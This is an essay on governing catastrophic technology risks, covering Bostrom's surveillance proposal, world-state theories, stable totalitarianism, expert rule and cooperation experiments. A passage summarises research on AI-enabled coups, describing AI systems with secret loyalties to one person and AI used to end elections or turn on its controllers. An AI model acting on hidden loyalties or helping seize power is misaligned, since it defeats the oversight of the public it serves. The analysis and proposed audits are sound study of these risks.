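Bostrom argues for policing and governance partly by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks halting all invention would be nearly impossible, and that the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but mainly to gain time. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little against Type-1 threats. Nobody knows whether a given technology would need one malicious user to devastate civilisation, or a thousand, or a million. If the required number is equally likely to fall at any order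 of magnitude within a range spanning three to six orders, halving the number of malicious people would prevent only roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the cases, because halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. This matches Bostrom's estimate.

For policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world, at about 140 dollars per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of its economic output. The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from causing mass destruction. In a population of eight billion that is at least 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80. If each of those 80 could destroy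 a city, up to 80 cities could be lost. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, the police would have to stop all 8,000.

A single country without such controls could therefore endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refuses them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. His argument conflicts most directly with constitutional democracy here, because courts that enforce a right to privacy could leave the world vulnerable.

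Bostrom does not, however, propose a global police state. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he explicitly gives no verdict on whether they do. He does not claim that autocracies govern better or that democracies should become autocracies, but he also doesn't require the global authority to be democratic, or even fully legitimate. For this one danger, he thinks a superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

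A sceptic might object that humanity has invented a great many technologies and none has destroyed civilisation. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and past inventions are indeed a poor guide to what advanced biotechnology, for example, will make easy. A stronger objection is that defences may improve as fast as weapons. Bostrom accepts this for some technologies and recommends starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He doubts that such measures would cover every case, and for some technologies attackers may keep their advantage however much defences improve.

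Another objection is that governments could wait until a black ball appears before building such intrusive institutions. Bostrom answers that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger could publish a dangerous recipe in an afternoon. States might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government turns it on. One safeguard would be to require the consent of several independent bodies before anyone could use it. Even so, the people who ran the system would have motives as diverse as everybody else's, and repression could drive more people into the apocalyptic residual.

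Whether a ruler would want to reduce the risk depends on the vulnerability. Even a selfish dictator would want to stop people from destroying the capital with home-made bombs, so a dictator able to prevent Type-1 threats would probably be willing to do so. With Type-2a threats, the dictator is one of the people tempted to strike first. More control at home gives such a ruler no reason to give up a weapon, and Bostrom notes that stronger social control may have made wars between states worse. His hypothesis therefore gives very little support to autocracy as an answer to arms races, but it does support an authority above states, whatever regimes those states have.

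### A world state or a federation

A world state would have no foreigners onto whom it could shift the harms of its policies. Dante, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), argued that a monarch who possessed everything would have nothing further to desire, and so would keep the lesser kings at peace. But a monarch with no outside rivals could still care more about staying in power than about the population's safety.

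In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a ruler who treats the state as property can start a war without giving up a single banquet or hunt. Citizens have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage, so he reasoned that a state that needs their consent will be more cautious. Kant called such a state a republic, meaning a representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He considered direct democracy a form of despotism. His republic is fairly close to an electoral constitutional democracy, but his argument applies less well to transnational technology risks than to war. Citizens are cautious about war because they suffer much of the harm, whereas an exported risk mostly harms people who have no vote in the state that creates it.

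Kant thought a world republic was the rational arrangement for relations between republics. Since states would not accept one, he settled for a "negative surrogate", a growing alliance that would prevent war without ruling its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that laws lose their force as a government expands, until a "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. Pauline Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein think he was objecting only to conquest or colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disputes this, because Kant accepted that ordinary states usually began in violence too, and a violent origin need not make a state despotic. If Kleingeld is right, the warning does not apply to a world republic that states join freely. Their unwillingness to join would still be a serious obstacle, as it was when the Baruch Plan for international control of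 atomic energy failed after the Second World War.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that this unwillingness will not last. He defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. States would have to stop seeing one another as military threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding common decisions about force. They could keep their local politics and even their armies. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, although his argument doesn't depend on the date.

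He relies on two pressures. Rivalry between states leads them to develop ever more destructive weapons, which raises the cost of war. People and groups also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights, and they resist arrangements that deny it. Wendt describes five stages:

1. States recognise no rights in one another.
2. They recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
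3. They renounce war among themselves.
4. They promise to defend one another.
5. They give a common authority the power to enforce that promise.

He considers each of the first four stages unstable. Even under collective defence, a member can leave and rearm, and recognition that depends on another state's goodwill is insecure.

Wendt concedes that weapons alone would not produce a world state, because nuclear deterrence lets states prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. His theory therefore relies heavily on the desire for recognition, which might not be enough. A rich great power could respond to weaker states' demands with repression or concessions instead of joining them under a common authority. *Wendt's violation of the constructivist project* (2005) objects that very little apart from death lies beyond human choice. Because Wendt allows for setbacks and many possible routes,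 almost any history short of the end state is compatible with his theory. It seems safer to conclude that a world state is possible than that it is inevitable.

He answers Kant's fear of despotism by arguing that a world empire would be unstable, since the people it refused to treat as equals would eventually revolt. He also makes the fair point that under the alternative, sovereign states already kill foreigners without being accountable to them. But he admits that unequal political orders have survived for long periods. His theory predicts that a global tyranny would fall in the long run, which could mean a thousand years, and it does little to explain whether people could revolt under the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

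In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney looks for a structure that would depend on neither the ruler's goodwill nor a successful revolt. He argues that security requires people to avoid both anarchy, where no authority restrains states, and hierarchy, where one authority dominates them. Technology has extended this requirement to the entire globe. His solution is a world government whose members bind one another without a single ruler. He calls this structure "negarchy", and in *The Philadelphian system* he offers the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as a historical example. The states kept their own militias, and the constitution divided power both within the central government and between it and the states.

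The example also shows how such a system can go wrong, since the Union ended in civil war and, while it lasted, its rules protected slavery in the member states that practised it. Its founding members had similar institutions and a recent common enemy, whereas a world union would have to restrain nuclear powers with very different regimes. Still, Deudney best answers the problem of motive, because his union gives each member some means of stopping the others, including any that wants to rule them. But members can also block one another when a danger calls for quick action.

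### Power that becomes permanent

Totalitarian rule has so far been limited because every tyrant has died and every totalitarian state has had rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could remove the rivals, and that new technology could weaken the limit set by a tyrant's death. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour beyond what they need to stay in power, and estimates that they caused over 100 million civilian deaths in the twentieth century. According to the summary of his account in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, these regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed control.

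In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders remains committed to it. Isolating future leaders from the outside world would help keep them loyal, but an isolated country falls dangerously behind its rivals. A regime that governed the whole world would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone. Its subjects would also have nowhere to flee, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out, and no freer society to serve as an example.

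In the 2008 chapter, Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He raised it to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These are guesses, but taken at face value they mean that, in Bostrom's trade-off, a world government would have to lower the chance of some equally bad catastrophe by about 25 percentage points to be justified. The 25 per cent figure probably overstates the danger of a voluntary federation, because it also covers cases where a totalitarian state conquers all the others. On the other hand, civilisation could recover from many events that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but perhaps not from a permanent tyranny.

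Others think the danger is real but smaller or more remote. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50 per cent, even if a world government already exists. 80,000 Hours notes that a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. Dominating much of the world would be much easier if states had already handed their armies to a common authority.

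Advanced AI could also make the remaining steps easier. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, spy and administer for them, and those people can refuse. The officials who removed Khrushchev succeeded because the KGB cooperated. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this check. A head of government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or ministry later adopts. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattack. This could happen in a democracy too, where an elected leader who controlled such systems could use them to end free elections.

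AI might also solve Caplan's problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a set of goals and enforce them for millions of years. This assumes that developers can make AI follow its instructions very reliably. If they can't, a dictator's AI guards could turn on the dictator and endanger everyone else too.

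Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, having them refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities so that none has a monopoly. Sharing access conflicts with Bostrom's concern about Type-1 threats, because every additional user is another person who might cause a disaster or let the technology leak. A small number of vetted institutions that watch one another would reduce both dangers, but only if they stay independent, because a ruler who could replace all their heads would again have a monopoly.

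## Arguments for rule by experts, and the accountability objection

Shearman and Smith wanted scientifically trained rulers to replace elected ones. A more moderate position keeps elections but gives experts authority over particular technologies. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The decisive questions about a dangerous technology are technical, such as how often a reactor will fail or how easily a virus will spread.
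2. Experts answer these questions better than voters or politicians do.
3. Experts who don't face elections can give more weight to harms that lie decades away.
4. States therefore manage such technologies better if they let experts decide.

Most people would agree that engineers know more about reactors than voters do. The claim about elections is less obvious, and the best theory supporting it comes from economics.

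### The central bank model

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can fail its citizens even when it wants exactly what they want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives one of their examples. Storms hit an empty stretch of coast so often that protecting a town there would cost too much, so nobody should live there. The government announces that it will build no defences, but people settle anyway because they know it would want to protect them once they were there. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best today stops being the best once people have acted on it.

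Inflation works in a similar way. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 to a government, because it briefly raises employment, while inflation of π per cent does π² in harm. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can break it, produce 2 per cent and gain 4 overall (8 from higher employment minus 4 in harm). People foresee this and set wages and prices for 2 per cent. The inflation then surprises nobody, so employment doesn't rise, but the country still suffers the harm of 4. A central bank that cares only about inflation, and that the government cannot overrule, would choose zero inflation, and people would believe its promise to do so.

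The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research and thinks they were arguably an important cause of the low inflation that followed. The reforms did not guarantee low inflation, which passed 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in the euro area in 2022, although both had independent central banks.

Technology regulators can face the same problem as the government with the stormy coast. Ministers may threaten to refuse a licence to any reactor that fails a safety review, but once a company has spent ten billion dollars and hired thousands of people, they will be tempted to let it open. A company that expects this has less reason to design a safer reactor. A board whose members serve long fixed terms can make that threat more credibly. Such a board could also make agreements last longer if a new president who disliked a treaty could not order the board to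 stop applying it.

But a central bank gets a new inflation figure every month, and anyone can compare it with the target. A board that exists to prevent a catastrophe may go fifty years without one, and nobody will know whether it was skilful, lucky or far too strict. Free riding also differs from time inconsistency because it is a problem between states, not between a government and its own public. However expert it was, a national board with a mandate to serve its own citizens would reject the safety measure in the hundred-country example, because the measure costs each adopter 10 and brings it only 1.

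Independence also has to last when later politicians oppose it. In *Trump v. Cook*, on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could keep her seat on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while she fights President Trump's attempt to fire her. Presidents can still dismiss Federal Reserve governors if they establish a legal cause more carefully, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reported that on the same day the court held that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where a statute requires a cause. The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently partly because of a national "tradition of central banking protected from political interference". A new American agency for AI or engineered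 viruses would have no such tradition, so Congress probably could not give its head the same security.

### Epistemic communities

Experts can also influence states without having any power over them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, describes epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members of such a network share:

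- principles that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common set of practices for dealing with the problem, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

Experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A minister who doesn't know how fast a gas destroys ozone can't tell whether a ban would serve the country, so the minister asks specialists, often after a crisis. Their answer may change what the government thinks its interests are. Some specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which makes their influence last. If specialists from the same network also advise other governments, national positions can converge before negotiations start. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels are a well-known example of scientific advice within a treaty.

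Expert networks can influence both democracies and autocracies. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) gives an American epistemic community a key role in nuclear arms control, although this community was really several factions with common rivals. Arms control needed Soviet agreement, so the community's ideas also had to persuade people in an autocracy. However, a specialist whose government punishes dissent may not be free to report an unwelcome finding, which makes a shared scientific view harder to establish.

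Haas makes fairly modest claims about how much experts achieve. Leaders may consult them to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame later. Earlier studies found that scientists had only slight and passing effects on American policy, and that governments guarded their autonomy on technical matters as closely as on security. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) reports that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases can't show how often experts agreed and governments ignored them. Climate change is at least one example, since Chesterman says the scientific consensus is fairly clear but action is very difficult. He sees no consensus on AI, and much of the debate takes place in separate communities, one of which has campaigned on military robots since about 2009. The UN's new scientific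 panel on AI will have to work across these divisions.

### Advising, setting standards and ruling

Experts who only advise raise few worries about accountability, because ministers can ignore them. Experts who set standards have more power than their legal position implies. No government has to obey the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a charity registered in Britain, but many countries have written into law its recommended limit of 1 millisievert a year on the public's exposure to radiation from planned, non-medical sources. Experts who rule, such as central bankers, make decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval.

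Epistocracy is mainly a proposal about voters. In The National Interest's *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan sets out four versions. A state could require citizens to pass a test of political knowledge before they vote, or it could give extra votes to those who pass. It could let a council of knowledgeable people veto laws. Or everyone could vote and take a quiz, and statisticians would use the results to estimate what the same public would have chosen if it were well informed. Only the veto council looks much like technocracy.

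Brennan compares ignorant voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. Voters impose their choices on others, and he counts foreigners among the victims. This makes the argument relevant to transnational technology risks, but his remedies give those foreigners no power. A well-informed electorate could still knowingly vote for policies that endanger people abroad. Another problem is who would write the test of voter competence. Brennan suggests that voters could choose it, since he thinks defining competence is easier than deciding on trade policy. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, agrees with much of his criticism of democracy but suspects that nobody knows enough to make epistocracy work well.

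### Facts and values in a safety limit

The weakest premise in the technocratic argument is that the decisive questions are technical. Suppose several countries set up an expert board to decide how many laboratories may carry out experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The experiments help researchers develop vaccines, but a virus could escape.

The board's scientists estimate that each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of a leak that starts an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 100,000 people on average. That is 200 expected deaths a year per laboratory. They also estimate how many lives the vaccines would save. The people saved would all be in the member countries, but four fifths of the people killed by a leak would be elsewhere. The table gives expected numbers per year.

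| Laboratories allowed | Lives saved by vaccines | Deaths from leaks | Net benefit, all lives equal | Net benefit, deaths abroad ignored | Net benefit, leak deaths counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,100 | 500 |
| 20 | 5,500 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,700 | −2,500 |

Better evidence could correct the estimates of lives saved and deaths from leaks, but no experiment can settle how to weigh them, because that is a value judgement. If the board counts all lives equally, the best of these limits is 10 laboratories. If it ignores deaths outside the member countries, the best limit is 20. If it counts each leak death twice, perhaps because the victims never agreed to the risk, the best limit is 5. Haas concedes that even technical decisions generally involve "who is to get what in society and at what cost".

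Value judgements can also affect the estimates. If the evidence is compatible with any leak rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, a cautious board might use 0.4. This doubles the expected deaths and leads to a limit of 5, without anyone having to mention values. Publishing the estimates and the weights separately would make such choices easier to spot. Elected governments, or assemblies chosen by lot, could then set the weights and leave the estimates to scientists. But a government that answers only to voters in the member countries has an obvious motive to choose 20.

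### Knowledge and the right to command

Some defenders of democracy object to rule by experts by denying that political questions have true answers, or that a few people know them better than everyone else. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the philosopher David Estlund finds neither objection conclusive. Both look especially weak for technology risks, since a laboratory's leak rate, for example, has a true value that a virologist can probably estimate better than a layperson.

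In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) instead rejects the inference from knowledge to authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what is best for a patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, even mistaken ones. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to a proposal to give economists extra votes. Even if economists do know best, he thinks the proposal fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do.

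Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is better than chance and reasonable people can accept it. His requirement that reasonable people can accept the procedure may be too strict, since some reasonable people also doubt that elections produce good decisions.

His objection is strongest against experts who appoint themselves. If an elected parliament creates a safety board and limits its powers, the board can cite the parliament as the source of its authority. This answer doesn't help people in countries that never joined but still live with the risk the board allows, and it does little for people whose dictator joined on their behalf.

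### Capture by industry

Industry lobbies can capture even a regulator that doesn't answer to voters, and the imbalance that helps them sway elected governments makes this easier. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik note in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that capture is particularly likely when the majority's interests are uncertain or far in the future, as they are with rare disasters.

They offer delegation to independent bodies as a remedy, but a regulator can become dependent on the people it regulates. Chesterman observes that regulators of AI need technical knowledge and infrastructure that the leading companies increasingly control. A board that has to borrow specialists from those companies, or rely on their tests, will struggle to contradict them. Governments can reduce the danger by employing their own testers, requiring board members to disclose their finances, and barring them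 from industry jobs for some years after they leave. These measures cost money and may put off some of the best candidates.

### Whether an international body can be accountable

Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of democratic countries already find it notoriously difficult to control their own governments' major foreign policy decisions. Dahl saw no reason to think that citizens of many countries could ever control an international system as well as they control decisions at home.

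Even the meaning of democracy is unclear at the international level. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999) points out that international bodies often have members with vastly different populations, and usually not all of them are democracies. If each country has one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people count as much as India's 1.4 billion. Allocating votes by population would give China's government about a sixth of them, even though Chinese voters cannot remove it.

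Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replies that critics compare international bodies with a democratic ideal that no country meets. Real democracies don't hold popular votes on whether to approve medicines, because few citizens have the time or training to judge them. He finds that the European Union is about as accountable as its members' own political systems, because it has a limited mandate, internal checks, an elected parliament and oversight by national governments. He warns against generalising hastily from Europe, and this caution is justified because the EU admits only democracies. A body that included every state able to build a dangerous technology would often have to admit autocracies, whose citizens could not hold it to account through their governments.

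Keohane and colleagues go further and argue that international bodies can strengthen democracy at home. Members of the US Congress used to trade votes for tariffs that protected one another's local industries, which led to the very high Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. From 1934 Congress let the president negotiate mutual reductions with other countries. This gave American exporters a reason to oppose protection at home, because it kept foreign markets closed to them. International trade rules later reinforced this arrangement and helped the majority, who gained from trade, against smaller, better-organised groups.

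Safety agreements could create similar allies, since a company that already follows strict rules at home gains if its foreign rivals have to follow them too. But Keohane and colleagues accept that an elite body that repeatedly overrode the informed will of the people would be "benign technocracy, perhaps, but not democracy". They also admit that international rules can thwart the public, and describe a 1991 ruling by a trade panel against an American law to protect dolphins from tuna fishing. Protests kept the ruling from taking effect, which is encouraging but depended on people being free to protest.

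Critics objected that better policy is not the same as more democracy. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik answered in *Multilateralism and Democracy* that limiting popular participation can make a system more representative, for instance by blocking special interests. This dispute is partly about the meaning of "democracy". For people exposed to a dangerous technology, it matters more whether anyone can correct an expert board's mistakes.

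The simplest safeguard is to let governments take the authority back, but this conflicts with the reason for delegating it. If ministers can overrule the board whenever a decision is unpopular, companies and foreign governments will expect them to. Britain has a sensible compromise for interest rates. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England decides how to meet it, and the governor must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in an open letter. Parliament can change the arrangement, but only by passing a law in public. Governments could similarly choose the acceptable level of technology risk and let a board of experts set the limit that achieves it.

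Courts can make a board follow its mandate and hear the people it affects. Few international bodies answer to a court of their own, but domestic and regional courts sometimes provide a check instead. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down a European measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN Security Council sanctions list, because he had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Kadi had a remedy because European judges were willing and able to rule against their own governments.

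## Experiments, citizens' assemblies and opinion surveys

Estlund's objection to rule by experts is about whether people ought to obey a rule they had no part in making. Researchers can separately test whether people do obey such a rule by giving two groups the same rule but letting only one of them choose it.

### Voted rules and imposed rules

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, ran such a test with 276 undergraduates at Brown University. In groups of four, the students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, each time with a random member of their group. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10.

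Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player whose partner cooperates earns more by cooperating too (50 points) than by defecting (48). But cooperating is still risky, and worthwhile only if the other player is more than about 94 per cent likely to cooperate. In some groups the computer decided at random whether to impose the fine, regardless of the votes, and the players were told this.

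In the next round, 72 per cent of players cooperated in groups that had adopted the fine by vote, compared with 50 per cent in groups where the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap arises because people who vote for a fine tend to be more cooperative anyway, and groups that adopt one have more of them. It is therefore fairer to compare players who voted the same way.

| How the player voted | Cooperation when the group chose the fine | Cooperation when the computer imposed it |
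|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated more when their votes counted, but at first this made no difference to its opponents. After adjusting for how people voted, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it.

This is good evidence that voting can make a rule work better, but most of the benefit came from the rule itself. Voters have to adopt the rule first, and 47 per cent of these players voted against it. Across all the groups whose votes counted, including those that rejected the fine, only 43 per cent of players cooperated. A dictator who always imposed the fine would have done about as well as democracy did, or slightly better, though the experiment does not test whether a real dictator would choose to impose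 it.

Later studies have not settled how general the effect is. *The Democracy Effect*, by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, confirmed it in the original data with a new statistical method but did not find it in a new experiment, where people's pay did not depend on one another's effort. *Majority rule or dictatorship?*, by Liu and van der Heijden (2019), found no evidence that groups cooperate more under institutions they have chosen by majority vote. In *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace* (2023), by contrast, teams of three worked more productively when their own vote, rather than chance, decided whether to make shirking less rewarding.

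In China the effect was reversed. *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2013) studied 150 migrant workers at a company that stressed Confucian values, along with students at a leading university in Beijing. Players in groups of three could each put up to ten tokens into a common fund, which paid every member half a token for each token contributed. A rule fined anyone who gave less than all ten. The fine was only two tokens, and a player who kept all ten gained five before the fine, so a selfish player would have ignored the rule. Both workers and students contributed most when the experimenters imposed the rule. People who placed a high value on obeying authority accounted for this result, while those who valued it less gave more when the group had voted.

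How people respond to a vote therefore seems to depend on what they regard as a legitimate source of rules. This complicates global agreements, because a procedure that strengthens compliance in one member state may have no effect in another.

### Votes that protect later generations

Many technology risks fall on people who are not yet born and can neither vote nor retaliate. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues modelled this problem as a game. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for another five players; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows.

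When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group survived the first, and none lasted to the fourth. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, all five will do so only about 15 per cent of the time, and a single greedy player is often enough to empty the pool.

The researchers then had each group vote, and every member took the median of the five proposed amounts. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games. Under this rule, a pool needs only three restrained players out of five. If the same 68 per cent of players show restraint, the chance of a group having at least three is about 81 per cent. Voting also raised the share of players showing restraint by 20 percentage points, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to make a sacrifice.

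The result depended on the vote binding everyone. In another version, three of the five players followed a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games. After fifteen generations, 84 per cent of available pools survived when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5 per cent survived when it bound three. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

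This finding has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 prominent experiments and confirmed 13 of them, though the effects averaged about half their original size. *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists Hauser and colleagues' study as successfully replicated.

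Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a later version with 415 online participants in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. They set the safe limit at 40 units but told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without voting, groups refilled 17 per cent of pools when they knew the exact limit and 23 per cent when they did not. With voting, they refilled 88 and 85 per cent respectively. The samples were small (83 group decisions in all), but the effect of voting was very large.

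### Catastrophes with an unknown threshold

Unlike the players in those groups, states usually cannot outvote one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, came closer to real negotiations by letting players make nonbinding proposals and pledges. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. Some groups knew that unless they bought at least 150 chips in total, a catastrophe would cost each player €15. Others knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200.

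Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they also knew exactly how much damage it would do. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 faced certain catastrophe and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. The groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets but bought only about half as many chips. Nearly all players kept their pledges when they knew the threshold, while at least three quarters broke them when they did not.

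The payoffs explain most of this result. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can either spend €6 on the last 15 or lose €15, so free riding leaves that player worse off. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the direct payment, but most such chips cost €1. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group, the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

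The same reasoning shows how narrow the range must be to help. If the range is w chips wide, an extra chip within it is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only when w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided the catastrophe when the range was 20 chips wide or more, but 40 per cent of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

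More precise scientific warnings might help groups avoid a dangerous threshold even if they come partway through the effort. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in which groups tried to raise enough money to reach a threshold. When the threshold was known to be 120 dollars, 90 per cent of groups raised enough. When it could be anything from 0 to 240 dollars, 30 per cent raised 120. When a warning halfway through narrowed that range to 108–132 dollars, 70 per cent did, although with ten groups in each condition the increase could be due to chance. A vaguer warning had little effect.

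Nobody can state the danger threshold for virus research or advanced AI nearly this precisely. Experts can choose a limit for a treaty, but players in these games responded to where they thought the catastrophe lay. If governments doubt that crossing the treaty's limit will hurt them, the treaty needs another penalty to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions against countries that don't join, as in the Montreal Protocol.

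### How far volunteers can stand for states

The Brown students earned about $25 each, and the online players in the later pool game earned at most $1.75. A government's decision on a weapon or an energy source involves far more money and sometimes the survival of the regime. The players were also equals, while a few states are so powerful that others can hardly punish them.

Governments also negotiate on behalf of other people, and this changes behaviour. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) compared groups of six individuals with groups of six "countries", each made up of three players and represented by one of them. In the first game, 60 per cent of the groups of individuals raised enough money to prevent a simulated climate disaster, but only 33 per cent of the groups of representatives did.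 Players then tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less and so passed the cost to other countries, as one would expect from the lobbying and free-rider arguments. The groups of representatives later caught up, largely because the generous representatives gave more to make up for the selfish ones.

Enforcement is the largest difference between these experiments and the treaty system. A computer collected the fines at Brown and applied the median vote in the pool game, and no player could refuse or leave. These binding majority votes resemble those of a national parliament or a world federation much more than they resemble a treaty. The groups in which two players were not bound by the vote are closer to the treaty system, and most of them failed.

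None of these experiments compared a democratic state with an authoritarian one. The imposed rules came from a computer or an experimenter with nothing to gain, whereas a real autocrat chooses rules partly to stay in power. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest applying their result to small settings, such as villages and firms. For states, the experiments are most useful as tests of particular mechanisms. The best supported are that a few holdouts can undo a majority's restraint and that uncertainty about a threshold encourages free riding.

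### The case for choosing decision-makers by lot

If voters favour representatives who shift costs onto others, one response is to choose representatives by lot instead. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) for giving real power to assemblies chosen this way. She says elections favour people who are already wealthy, confident or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance and produces a group that resembles the population. She also expects such a group to reason well, because people with different experiences notice different problems and solutions. Here she draws on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The model assumes that members recognise a better solution when one of them finds it, which is less likely when they disagree about values.

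Assembly members chosen by lot don't have to fund campaigns or win re-election, so they should be freer to consider harms decades away. But they may still favour their own country. In Milinski and colleagues' first game, representatives chosen at random still contributed less than people playing for themselves. A global assembly could reduce the pressure to put national interests first by having its members speak for themselves instead of for their governments.

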